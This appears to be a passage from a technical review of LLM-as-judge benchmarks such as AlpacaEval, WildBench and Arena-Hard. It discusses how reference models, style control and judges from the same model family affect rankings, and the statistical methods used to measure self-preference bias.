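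Over a wide range of models, the extra references add little. Lin and colleagues compared WildBench with Chatbot Arena's human ratings on 14 models. Without the length penalty, scores averaged over the three references had a Pearson correlation of 0.973 with the human ratings. With a single reference, the correlation was 0.974 for Claude 3 Haiku, 0.965 for Llama 2 70B and 0.961 for GPT-4 Turbo.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues found a much larger difference on close pairs. For gaps under 2 points, tau was 0.455 for the averaged score, zero for Haiku alone and negative for each of the other two. Their appendix lists the scores of all 21 models, so readers can count the pairs behind these numbers. In every row, the last column of this table uses the same 11 pairs, which are those that are close on the averaged score.

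| Score | Pairs under 2 points apart | In the right order | Small-gap tau | Right among the same 11 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three references | 11 | 8 | 0.455 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 3 | 0.000 | 7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 | 3 | −0.333 | 5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7 | 2 | −0.429 | 4 |

The evidence for averaging is therefore weak. Random guessing would order at least 8 of 11 independent pairs correctly about 11% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Xu, Gaur and colleagues leave out WildBench's small-gap results because it had fewer than 15 pairs. The close pairs also differ from row to row, and on the common set Haiku orders only one fewer pair correctly than the average does. Over all 210 pairs, the two taus are 0.890 and 0.900, a difference of about one pair.

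Averaging also costs three times as much as using Haiku alone. Lin and colleagues estimate that grading one model's answers individually costs about five dollars, and that the three-reference comparison costs three to four times as much.

### Mixing references without paying more

WildBench gives each candidate a variety of references and triples the number of verdicts. Either change could improve the ranking. To separate these effects, Xu, Gaur and colleagues kept the total at 805 verdicts per candidate on AlpacaEval. They sorted possible references into four groups by Chatbot Arena rating. For each prompt, they drew one reference at random from a chosen set of groups, then fitted the Bradley-Terry model to the verdicts.

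None of the six combinations consistently improved agreement with the human ranking. Over all pairs, their tau with that ranking was between 0.672 and 0.717, while single references averaged between 0.705 and 0.752, depending on their group. For gaps under 2 points, tau was between 0.045 and 0.080 for the combinations, while the group averages for single references ranged from −0.006 to 0.136.

Mixing references also has drawbacks. The Bradley-Terry fit must estimate the strength of each reference from only a fraction of the verdicts. Two candidates' results on a prompt are also less comparable if the candidates are judged against different references.

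These results suggest that any advantage of WildBench's average comes mostly from the extra verdicts. The two benchmarks have different prompts and judges' instructions, so the comparison is indirect. But extra verdicts may help more if they come from additional prompts. When Gao and colleagues held the number of verdicts constant, agreement with Chatbot Arena fell as they made more comparisons on fewer prompts. A developer collecting 3,000 verdicts per candidate might therefore do better with 3,000 prompts and one reference than with 1,000 prompts and three. Neither study tested that choice directly, and using more prompts also means generating more answers.

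### A middling reference, or no rule at all?

Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise choosing a mid-ranked model as the reference, because rankings made with the strongest and weakest references agreed least with a judge's round-robin ranking. Xu, Gaur and colleagues tested 46 candidates and 20 references, again with AlpacaEval's prompts and judge, and conclude that there is no clear rule for choosing a reference.

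Their appendix gives each reference's Chatbot Arena rating, its win rate against GPT-4 Preview and the tau between the ranking it produces and the human one. The references can be sorted by either measure of strength. This table shows the average tau for the strongest five, the middle ten and the weakest five.

| References sorted by | Strongest five | Middle ten | Weakest five |
|---|---|---|---|
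| Chatbot Arena rating | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.717 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Preview | 0.755 | 0.743 | 0.717 |

The table supports the advice to avoid weak references. The five weakest references misorder about 16 more of the 1,035 model pairs than the middle ten do, going by the Chatbot Arena ratings. ChatGLM2 6B, the weakest, has the lowest tau, 0.673.

The table does not support the advice at the strong end. When references are ranked by human rating, the strongest five are less than two pairs behind the middle ten, and when they are ranked by win rate, the strongest five are slightly ahead. The best single reference, Yi-34B-Chat (0.795), is ninth of the 20 by human rating but fifth by win rate, so whether it counts as middling depends on which ranking is used.

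However, the list has no reference as dominant as o3 was on Arena-Hard. According to the text, the list includes GPT-4 Preview, but the appendix doesn't list it. The strongest reference listed there, GPT-4o mini, wins only 45% of its comparisons with GPT-4 Preview. The table therefore can't show what happens when a reference beats nearly every candidate.

The official raw win rate, which uses GPT-4 Preview as the reference, has a tau of 0.815 with the human ranking. If that figure covers the same 46 models, GPT-4 Preview does better than all 20 alternatives. This is surprising because it did badly as a reference in the re-scored human votes and was one of the worst at reproducing DeepSeek-V3's round-robin ranking in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' AlpacaEval test. The three tests have different targets and judges. A reference can reproduce a judge's full ranking poorly and still agree well with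 people if comparing models against it removes some of the judge's errors.

The case against any rule also rests on results for close models, where weak references seem to do best. The weakest of the four groups has the highest tau for gaps under 2 points (0.136) and under 5 points (0.303). It also comes closest to the human order within each quarter of the candidates. But the group has only three members, and the same gap in win rate reflects a larger difference in strength when win rates are lopsided. Moving from 50% to 52% is a gain of 14 Elo points, while moving from 95% to 97%, against a weak reference, is a gain of 92. Pairs that look close against a weak reference can therefore include models that are far apart in strength and easy to order. A fair comparison would have to use the same pairs for every reference or measure the gaps in Bradley-Terry strength.

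The two papers are easier to reconcile if the aim is to choose a reference close in strength to the candidates, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues qualify their advice this way. The re-scored human votes also support this choice, since GPT-4 Preview was the best of the ten references for ranking the strongest models. When the candidates range from ChatGLM2 to GPT-4o, such a reference will be near the middle of that range. When they are all variants of one base model, the common starting point or an established baseline such as DPO would often be close enough.

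The official reference is sometimes suitable too. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, the leading variants of Llama 3 8B score close to 50% against GPT-4 Preview, so the judge rates them about as strong as the reference. Replacing it would hardly increase the number of prompts on which those variants get different verdicts. In *LSC-DPO*, by contrast, a DPO-trained version of Llama 3 8B scored 2.3% in one of the Arena-Hard re-tests. If that is a plain win rate without ties, this model and another with the same score could get different verdicts on at most 4.6% of the prompts. A weaker reference would help there, whereas resolving the one-point gaps between variants near 50% would take more prompts or human votes.

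## Arena-Hard under GPT-4.1 and under Gemini 2.5: one leaderboard, two judges

Arena-Hard 2.0, released in 2025, comes with two official judges, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both compare the same answers with the same references, so any difference between their rankings comes from how they judge those answers.

### References and judges in the two versions

Top models were scoring above 90% on Arena-Hard version 0.1 by the time version 2.0 appeared, according to *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA paper on training models with yes-or-no feedback. Version 2.0 has new prompts, a stronger reference for the hard prompts, and a separate creative writing set with its own reference.

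| Version and prompts | Reference | Judge | Same developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 500 hard prompts | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Yes, OpenAI |
| 2.0, 500 hard prompts | o3-mini | GPT-4.1 | Yes, OpenAI |
| 2.0, 500 hard prompts | o3-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| 2.0, 250 creative writing prompts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 | No |
| 2.0, 250 creative writing prompts | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes, Google |

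Neither judge is independent of both references. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the official judge, is independent of the reference used for the hard prompts but not the one used for creative writing.

### Style control

Arena-Hard can also adjust its scores for style. Li and colleagues add four features to the Bradley-Terry model: the length of the answer and the density of headers, bold text and lists. For answers from models A and B,

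log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ · z.

The vector z holds the four style differences, and γ measures how much each one affects the judge's preference. Each is computed as a relative difference, (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B), and then normalised. Before normalisation, answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a length difference of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33. AlpacaEval's length term would use a difference of 20 in both cases.

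To test style control, Li and colleagues told three models to write in more detail, to use as much markdown as possible, or to avoid markdown. Llama 3.1 70B rose from 44.5% to 53.5% when it wrote in more detail. With style control, those detailed answers scored 39.8%, slightly below the 41.7% for its ordinary answers. All three models got their best style-controlled score with no special instruction. But style control may overcorrect for markdown. Llama's heavily formatted answers scored 44.9% without style control, about the same as its ordinary answers, but almost seven points below them with it.

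Style control can also change which developer ranks first. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* lists average scores on version 0.1, apparently without style control. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview lead, and the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fifth. In the official style-controlled table, which Ecosyste.ms' *Arena-Hard-Auto* reproduces, two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet rank above both o1 models. Both tables used OpenAI models as judge and reference, so much of OpenAI's lead in the first came from length and formatting. A judge may prefer that style because it writes the same way, in which case style control also removes some of the judge's preference for its own model family.

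The correction has a practical flaw. AlpacaEval fits a length coefficient for each candidate separately, whereas Arena-Hard estimates one γ from every judgment on the user's computer. Wang and colleagues reran the official script on stored judgments, without generating any new answers, and got different scores:

| Candidate | Official, style control | Local rerun, style control | No style control |
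|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0% | 50.1% | 48.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 35.6% | 38.1% |

Both models lost 7.9 points in the rerun, so their order stayed the same, but their position relative to o3-mini, the reference that always scores 50%, changed. DeepSeek-R1 is clearly better than o3-mini in the official table and level with it in the rerun. For QwQ-32B, whether the correction raises or lowers the score depends on which judgments are stored on the computer. A developer who compares a locally computed score with the official ones could therefore report a gain or loss of eight points that has nothing to do with the model.

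### The makers' own check in 2024

Li and colleagues knew that GPT-4 Turbo might favour OpenAI's models. They compared its ranking of 20 models with the human ranking on Chatbot Arena's hard prompts, and did the same for an ensemble that combined the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many places each model gained (+) or lost (−) relative to the human ranking.

| Candidate | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Ensemble |
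|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4-0314 | +1 | +1 |
| GPT-4-0613 | 0 | −2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 | +1 | −1 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo-0314 | +1 | 0 |
| **OpenAI average** | **+0.6** | **−0.4** |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | −1 | −1 |
| Claude 2.0 | −2 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | −1 | +3 |
| **Anthropic average** | **−1.0** | **+0.5** |

The paper prints the Anthropic averages as −0.8 and +0.4, apparently because it divides the sum for four models by five.

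The shifts under GPT-4 Turbo are in the direction that family preference predicts, but they are tiny. The benchmark couldn't separate about 24 of the 190 model pairs with 95% confidence, so some neighbours would change places by chance. The check also can't detect whether GPT-4 Turbo overrates its own answers, because it was already first among the 20 models in the human ranking, and overrating them could widen its lead but not improve its rank.

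With the ensemble, the gap between the two developers goes from 1.6 places in OpenAI's favour to 0.9 in Anthropic's. Most of that reversal comes from Claude 2.1, without which the two averages are almost equal. Li and colleagues plausibly conclude that the ensemble has less self-bias, but they don't report what happened to Gemini Pro, which is the model to check after adding a Google judge because it is the only Google candidate among the 20.

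The ensemble also agreed slightly better with human voters. On the measure that counts only confidently separated pairs, it scored 91.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro alone scored 90.9% and 84.8%. Adding a weaker judge such as Llama 3 70B, which scored only 65.6%, could easily have made the result worse.

### Seven OpenAI models on top

Wang and colleagues observed that in the 2025 leaderboard judged by GPT-4.1, the top seven models all came from OpenAI. Gemini 2.5 Pro was eighth, only slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model from the judge's own family. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, only two OpenAI models ranked above it. At least five OpenAI models therefore fell below it, and it rose to third place if no other developer's model ranked higher.

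Wang and colleagues call this severe self-enhancement bias in GPT-4.1, and believe it is why the official configuration uses Gemini. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Pro was first on Chatbot Arena on 10 September 2025, while GPT-4.1 mini was 34th. On 18 May, according to a copy of the leaderboard in *Hunyuan-TurboS* (2025), Tencent's report on its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1446 points and GPT-4.1 mini had 1320. This 126-point gap means that people preferred Gemini's answer about 67% of the time.

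The judges' disagreement doesn't show which of them is biased. GPT-4.1 may overrate OpenAI's models, Gemini may overrate itself, or both. Gemini ranked two OpenAI models above itself, but this is weaker evidence of fairness than it looks, because a judge can favour itself and still rank a much stronger rival higher. Chatbot Arena's votes are some evidence in Gemini's favour, since voters ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro higher than it ranked itself. It was alone at the top in May and still shared first place in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* in October.

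The seven OpenAI models are also not independent pieces of evidence. The Arena-Hard 2.0 results in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) list o4-mini and o3-mini twice each, once at the normal setting and once at a high reasoning setting. If a judge favors the way o4-mini solves programming problems, both o4-mini entries rise.

Models from other developers can help separate the explanations. If GPT-4.1 was favouring OpenAI, replacing it with Gemini should lower the log-odds of OpenAI's candidates relative to those from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If Gemini favours Google, the same change should raise the log-odds of Google's candidates relative to that group. Comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro only with OpenAI's models mixes the two effects. Even the three-way comparison assumes that the judges would otherwise apply the same criteria.

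### What a neutral judge and human voters add

OpenAI's lead at the very top doesn't seem to depend on an OpenAI judge. DeepSeek-V3 also ranked o3 first when Don-Yehiya and colleagues used it as a judge. It comes from neither OpenAI nor Google, though DeepSeek has candidates of its own, so it isn't fully neutral. Chatbot Arena's voters ranked o3 second in May 2025. On *SciArena* (2025), where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature, o3 was in the top three with Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

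This gives only limited support to GPT-4.1's ranking, because the two judges' rankings don't conflict over o3. A judge that strongly favored its own family would also rank the best model first if that model came from its family. We need a neutral judge's ranking of the models that GPT-4.1 places above Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini places below it.

Human votes could settle that question if they covered similar prompts, but Chatbot Arena's general ranking includes all kinds of conversation, while Arena-Hard's main set is mostly programming and mathematics. Prompt type can affect rankings a great deal, even when people do the judging. In Chatbot Arena's May ranking, GPT-4.1 mini was 69 points behind the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on *SciArena* it was 82 points ahead. That difference of about 150 points, between two groups of human voters with different questions, is larger than the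 126-point gap between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro that almost disappeared with GPT-4.1 as judge. The contrast between first and 34th place is therefore poor evidence of favouritism on its own.

Arena-Hard's two prompt sets show a similar effect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* applies style control and ranks o3 first on both. But o3-mini on its high setting falls from fifth on the hard prompts to 18th on creative writing, and o4-mini falls from fourth to ninth. OpenAI's small reasoning models seem to specialize in technical work, so a benchmark made mostly of technical problems will rank them higher than a general audience would.

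Prompt type, however, can't explain why two judges disagree about the same answers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini might differ in how much they reward length or formatting, or in their own ability to answer the prompts. Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer and compares both candidates' answers with it. If GPT-4.1 makes a mistake in its own answer, a candidate that makes the same mistake will look correct. Models from one developer probably share more mistakes than unrelated models do, so a judge could favor models from its own developer even if it doesn't prefer their style.

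*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) tests a prompt that no longer asks the judge to write its own answer, compare the candidates with it or correct their errors. The judge outputs only a label, without an explanation. The paper makes these changes at once, so it evaluates their combined effect. Isolating the effect of the judge's own answer would require removing that step while keeping the explanation.

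### What the shared developer can explain

On the hard prompts, GPT-4.1 and the reference o3-mini both come from OpenAI. It is tempting to blame this for OpenAI's sweep of the top seven places. But as the AlpacaEval case showed, a bonus to the reference mostly cancels when we compare two candidates. Suppose GPT-4.1 adds 0.4 to the log-odds of every OpenAI answer, whoever the opponent is, and take candidates exactly as good as the reference:

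| Reference | OpenAI candidate | Other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 50% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 50% |

OpenAI's candidate leads by the same 0.4 in both rows. The bonus lowers the scores of other developers' candidates when o3-mini is the reference, and raises the scores of OpenAI's candidates when Gemini 2.0 Flash is. If strengths are roughly constant across prompts, the candidates rank in the same order with either reference. Only o3-mini itself may rank too high, as GPT-4 Preview can on AlpacaEval.

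The official configuration for hard prompts pairs a Google judge with an OpenAI reference, so the judge and reference come from different developers, but Gemini could still favour Google's candidates. On creative writing, where Gemini judges answers against those of Gemini 2.0 Flash, the main additional risk is that all models from other developers score too low.

### When the judge disappears

OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-4 Preview model that was the standard judge for Arena-Hard version 0.1 and that AlpacaEval also uses. The documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, still lists it as the default judge for Arena-Hard. After OpenAI withdraws GPT-4.1 in January 2027, no new models can be added to the comparison of version 2.0's two judges.

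Anyone can still recompute the old scores from the stored judgments, at least without style control. To place new candidates on the old scale, one could have both the old judge and its replacement score a few old candidates while both are available, then use the average difference to convert the scores. That works only if the new judge shifts every candidate's score by the same amount, which did not happen when AlpacaEval's maintainers compared three judges. An ensemble is more vulnerable than a single judge, because losing any one member is enough to make new scores no longer comparable with old ones.

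A judge can also change while remaining available, if its developer updates the model behind the name. The script option that Wang and colleagues used identifies the judge only as "gemini-2.5", and Google released more than one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Candidates' names can be just as vague. The results table in *RLBFF* lists "DeepSeek R1" at 57.4%, but elsewhere the paper lists deepseek-r1 at 48.0% without style control. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could come from a later release under the same name.

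Other papers then cite these standings as evidence about the models. *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena standings, accessed on 14 August 2026, to support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro is better than Qwen3-235B. It warns readers to treat such orderings as "leaderboard-plausible" instead of authoritative. To check an Arena-Hard claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reader needs to know not only the access date but also whether the judge was GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

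## Testing whether judges favour their own family or just better answers

When GPT-4.1 put seven OpenAI models at the top of Arena-Hard, it may have favoured its own family, or those models may simply have given the best answers. The same doubt arises whenever a judge prefers its own answers. In Bradley-Terry terms,

log-odds that a judge picks its own answer = q + c,

where q is the real difference in quality between the two models and c is the undeserved bonus. A judge that picks its own answers 60% of the time has q + c = 0.41. That could be all quality, all favouritism, or a bonus of 0.6 that hides a slightly worse model. Statisticians call this an identification problem. More verdicts from the same judge measure the sum more precisely, but they can't separate its parts.

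Researchers have used human ratings, verdicts from unrelated models, or answer keys as a second measure of quality. Any error in that measure ends up in the estimate of c.

### Outside ratings as a control

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. The same nine models then graded all 5,364 answers on six criteria, such as helpfulness and logical correctness, and three trained annotators graded every answer on the same scales. The researchers fitted one regression to all the judges' scores:

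score = α + δ_j + β_j · S + γ_j · own + λ_F · family + η_d + error.

S is the average human rating of the answer. δ_j is how lenient judge j is in general, β_j is how closely its scores follow the human ones, and η_d is any constant shift on criterion d. The variable "own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and "family" is 1 if another model from its family did. γ_j measures self-preference and λ_F measures family preference. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, for example, a judge would give 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's, even though people rated both at 0.5.

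The two GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mainly on faithfulness to the source text, where the annotators saw little difference between models. GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models from their families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. The effects are small, around 0.02 on a scale that ends at 1, but that could be enough to decide a comparison between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

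Noise in the human ratings could produce some of this pattern. If 60% of the variation in the ratings reflects real quality and the rest is noise, the regression corrects for only about 60% of a real quality gap, and the remainder appears as self-preference. For a model whose answers are 0.05 better than the others', that remainder is 0.02, as large as the measured effect. The same error would give a weak model a negative score, and Llama 3 8B did score below zero. The annotators' agreement beyond chance was low (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.28, where 1 is perfect), partly because most answers got similar marks.

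Noise is a weaker explanation for the family effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet, which are weaker models, so an incomplete correction for quality should have lowered the estimated family bias. The main results also held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human ratings with ratings from judges in other families, and when they controlled for length.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, applied a simpler version of the idea to pairwise verdicts. They took the win rate that a judge gives itself and subtracted the win rate that three unrelated models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) give it by majority vote:

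self-preference = E[logistic(q + c)] − E[logistic(q)].

The table shows four judges on 500 AlpacaEval prompts, each comparing its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B.

| Judge | Win rate it gives itself | Win rate from outside judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.3% | 54.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
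| QwQ-32B | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

Qwen2.5-72B rated itself higher than Llama 3.1 70B rated it (50.0%), but the outside judges rated it higher still, so this doesn't look like favouritism. If a judge and the outside panel disagree on a quarter of the prompts, the standard error of each difference is about 2.2 points, and only the difference in the third row is distinguishable from zero, barely. The outside judges are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with human annotators 74% of the time in a check on 100 prompts.

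Small judges appeared far more biased, with Qwen2.5-0.5B showing 41.7 points of self-preference and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. But a judge that chose at random would give its own answers a 50% win rate. If outside judges gave those answers 8%, it would show 42 points of self-preference without favouring anyone. This measure therefore makes incompetent judges appear to favour themselves when their own answers are bad, and to underrate themselves when their own answers are good.

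### Tasks with an answer key

In mathematics and programming, a program can check which answer is right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics problems (MATH500), factual questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). They kept only the cases in which exactly one of the two answers was correct, and defined two rates:

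legitimate self-preference = (judge picks its own answer and is right) / (judge picks its own answer)

harmful self-preference = (judge picks its own answer and is wrong) / (the other answer is correct).

Both rates can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose the judge's answer is correct in 95 of 100 such cases and the other model's is correct in the remaining 5. If the judge picks its own answer in 93 of the 95 and 4 of the 5, its legitimate rate is 93/97 (96%) and its harmful rate is 4/5 (80%).

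Qwen2.5-72B had about this profile on MATH500, with a legitimate rate of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Across the 11 judges, those that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 depending on the task. A strong model's preference for its own answers is therefore mostly warranted on these tasks. But when a strong model is wrong, it tends to stick to its answer more often than a weak one.

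A judge that got a sum wrong will probably also believe the same wrong result from someone else. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They then measured

excess = P(judge votes for its own worse answer) − P(judge votes for another model's worse answer),

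with the same better answer as the opponent both times. For open-ended tasks, which have no answer key, other models decided which answer was worse.

| Judge and task | Vote for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 points |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | +22.9 points |
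| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | +6.8 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference found with earlier methods exceeded this control. Judges varied widely around this average. About half of Gemma 2 9B's apparent bias remained on AlpacaEval's prompts, while for many judges none remained.

The 10.4% also isn't an estimate of how much leaderboards are distorted, because Roytburg and colleagues count as self-preference only what depends on who wrote the answer. If a judge shares a misconception with its sibling models, it will vote for the same wrong answer whether a sibling or an unrelated model wrote it, so the excess is zero. The siblings would still gain on a leaderboard because they make that mistake more often.

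### Crossing every judge with every family

When judges from every model family compare the same answers, they serve as controls for each other, so the test needs no outside standard of quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used two sizes of model from each of four families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared all six pairings of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge evaluated its own answers, so the experiment measures only family preference.

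Let P(j, c) be the share of its comparisons that candidate family c wins with judge family j, counting ties as half. The obvious test for favouritism asks whether a judge supports its own family more than it supports the other three:

simple score = P(f, f) − average of P(f, c) over the other three families.

This test fails because the design is zero-sum: a win for one family is a loss for another. Each judge hands out six wins over the six pairings, and each family takes part in three of them, so the judge's four win rates always add up to 2. The other three families must then average (2 − P(f, f)) / 3, and the simple score becomes

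P(f, f) − (2 − P(f, f)) / 3 = (4/3) × (P(f, f) − 0.5).

The other families' results don't affect the simple score, which is the family's win rate with its own judge on a different scale. An impartial judge from a strong family will therefore look biased.

To see what the score mixes together, write each win rate as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc,

where b_c is the general strength of family c and g_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j in particular. The simple score equals (4/3) × (b_f + g_ff). Awuni and colleagues remove b_f by keeping the candidate fixed and changing the judge:

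corrected score = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other three judges = (4/3) × g_ff.

The strength b_f appears in both parts, so it cancels. The factor 4/3 appears because the extra support for a family sums to zero across the four judges.

| Family | Win rate with its own judge | With the other three judges | Simple score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +16.0 | +7.6 |
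| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +5.6 | +3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +5.7 | +8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | −0.4 | +7.6 |

By the simple score, Qwen is heavily biased and Yi isn't biased at all, but their scores are equal after the correction. The simple scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' Bradley-Terry strengths, while the corrected scores had a correlation of −0.24.

The average corrected score is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. This overstates what a candidate gains from a judge in its own family, because the zero-sum design still inflates the score. A judge that favours its own family takes those wins from the others, which lowers the average that the corrected score uses for comparison. Own-family judges gave their families an average win rate of 55.1%, where impartial judges would have given 50%, so the gain is about 5 points, or 36 Elo points.

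The same effect makes Llama's result doubtful. If each judge takes its bonus equally from the other three families, the four corrected scores imply bonuses of about 7 points for Gemma, 6 each for Qwen and Yi, and only 1.3 for Llama. Llama's score was significantly above zero, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.0 points, but even an impartial Llama judge would score about 2 because of the other judges' favouritism. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found no family preference in Llama judges either.

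Quality differences that vary from prompt to prompt could still affect the estimate, so Awuni and colleagues controlled for blind human verdicts on a subset of comparisons. The family effect rose only slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds. This check is weak because the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items.

Position bias probably makes the measured effect too small. In 55.4% of cases, the judges reversed their choice when the answers were swapped. These cases count as ties, which can't show favouritism. Excluding them gives a corrected score of 21.1 points, but this isn't a better estimate, because the exclusion also changes which judges and prompts carry the most weight.

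### Evidence on the judges of 2026

Few studies of the newest models use a full crossed panel, but many evaluations now re-score their results with a second judge. For judges X and Y, the useful quantity is a difference of differences:

D = (X's score − Y's score for X's family) − (X's score − Y's score for other models).

If X is simply more lenient, both brackets rise and D stays the same. In *GAUGE* (2026), which tests agents that handle tasks for simulated users, D was 0.75 on a seven-point scale, with Claude Opus 4.8 as X and GPT-5.5 as Y. As with Arena-Hard's two judges, this doesn't show which judge is partial. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still ranked the agents similarly, with a correlation of 0.92.

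In *Re-Search* (2026), a questioning game for language models, each of three open-weight judges rated its own family between 0.17 and 0.33 points higher than the other two judges did. The Qwen judge did so even though it ranked its own family last, so a judge that gives its own family a low rank may still be biased towards it.

Other evaluations found no preference for the judge's own family, or an effect in the opposite direction. *Taking the PULSE of Enterprise Workflows* (2026) replaced a GPT-5.6 judge with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The five systems kept their order, and the GPT judge gave the rival family's answers a larger lead than the Claude judge did. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025), DeepSeek V3.2 scored answers 0.11 to 0.13 lower than Gemini 3 Flash did, whether or not a DeepSeek model had written them. *Diffusion Large Language Models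 as Judges* (2026) reports a self-preference near zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 but a positive one for Gemma 4. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared a judge from the same family as its documentation agent with a panel from three other families. In 4 of 192 pairs, only the related judge preferred the agent, and in 48, only the panel did.

Some of these null results mean only that the ranking didn't change. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family. But on its task-accuracy score, the GPT-5.4 judge gave GPT-5.4 0.73 and Gemini 0.85, while the Gemini 3.1 judge gave them 0.67 and 0.90. That makes D = 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as large relative to the scale as the effect in *GAUGE*. Gemini was far enough ahead to rank above GPT-5.4 with either judge. On the other score, description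 quality, D was −0.03.

### Why a judge might favour its relatives

One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models which were better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. Roytburg and colleagues re-ran the experiment with their control, using GPT-5 to decide which summary was better. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for their own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones, by 18 to 23 points, so these two models showed no excess self-preference for recognition to explain. Self-recognition also cannot explain the crossed panel's results, because no judge in that panel saw its own text.

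There is better evidence that judges favour their own family because its answers are more familiar to them. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to the judge, using the average log-probability per token over the first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the rest, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 50% and 25%. Judges tended to favour the more predictable answer. Adding predictability to the regression reduced the family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds.

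This doesn't establish that familiarity causes the favouritism. A model may find good answers more predictable because it learned to write good answers, in which case predictability partly measures quality. Shared training could also make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. A direct test would vary how predictable answers are without changing their quality.

Shared style may also explain some self-preference. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style. For the pair of Llama 3.1 base models, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in the 8B version and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70B version. But the rewriting may also have repaired some of the weaker model's answers. That would bring the outside judges' win rate closer to 50%, which would reduce the apparent bias of a judge whose verdicts are partly random.

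The same researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of conversations. Llama's self-preference was then 2.1 points, compared with 6.1 for the version Meta had tuned, and Qwen's was 1.1, compared with 7.6 for Alibaba's version. Meta and Alibaba had used different data. Models that learn from the same examples write more alike, so each has less of a distinct style to prefer. A candidate trained on the judge's answers may likewise pick up the judge's style and be favoured for it.

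### Reasoning, correction and unrelated judges

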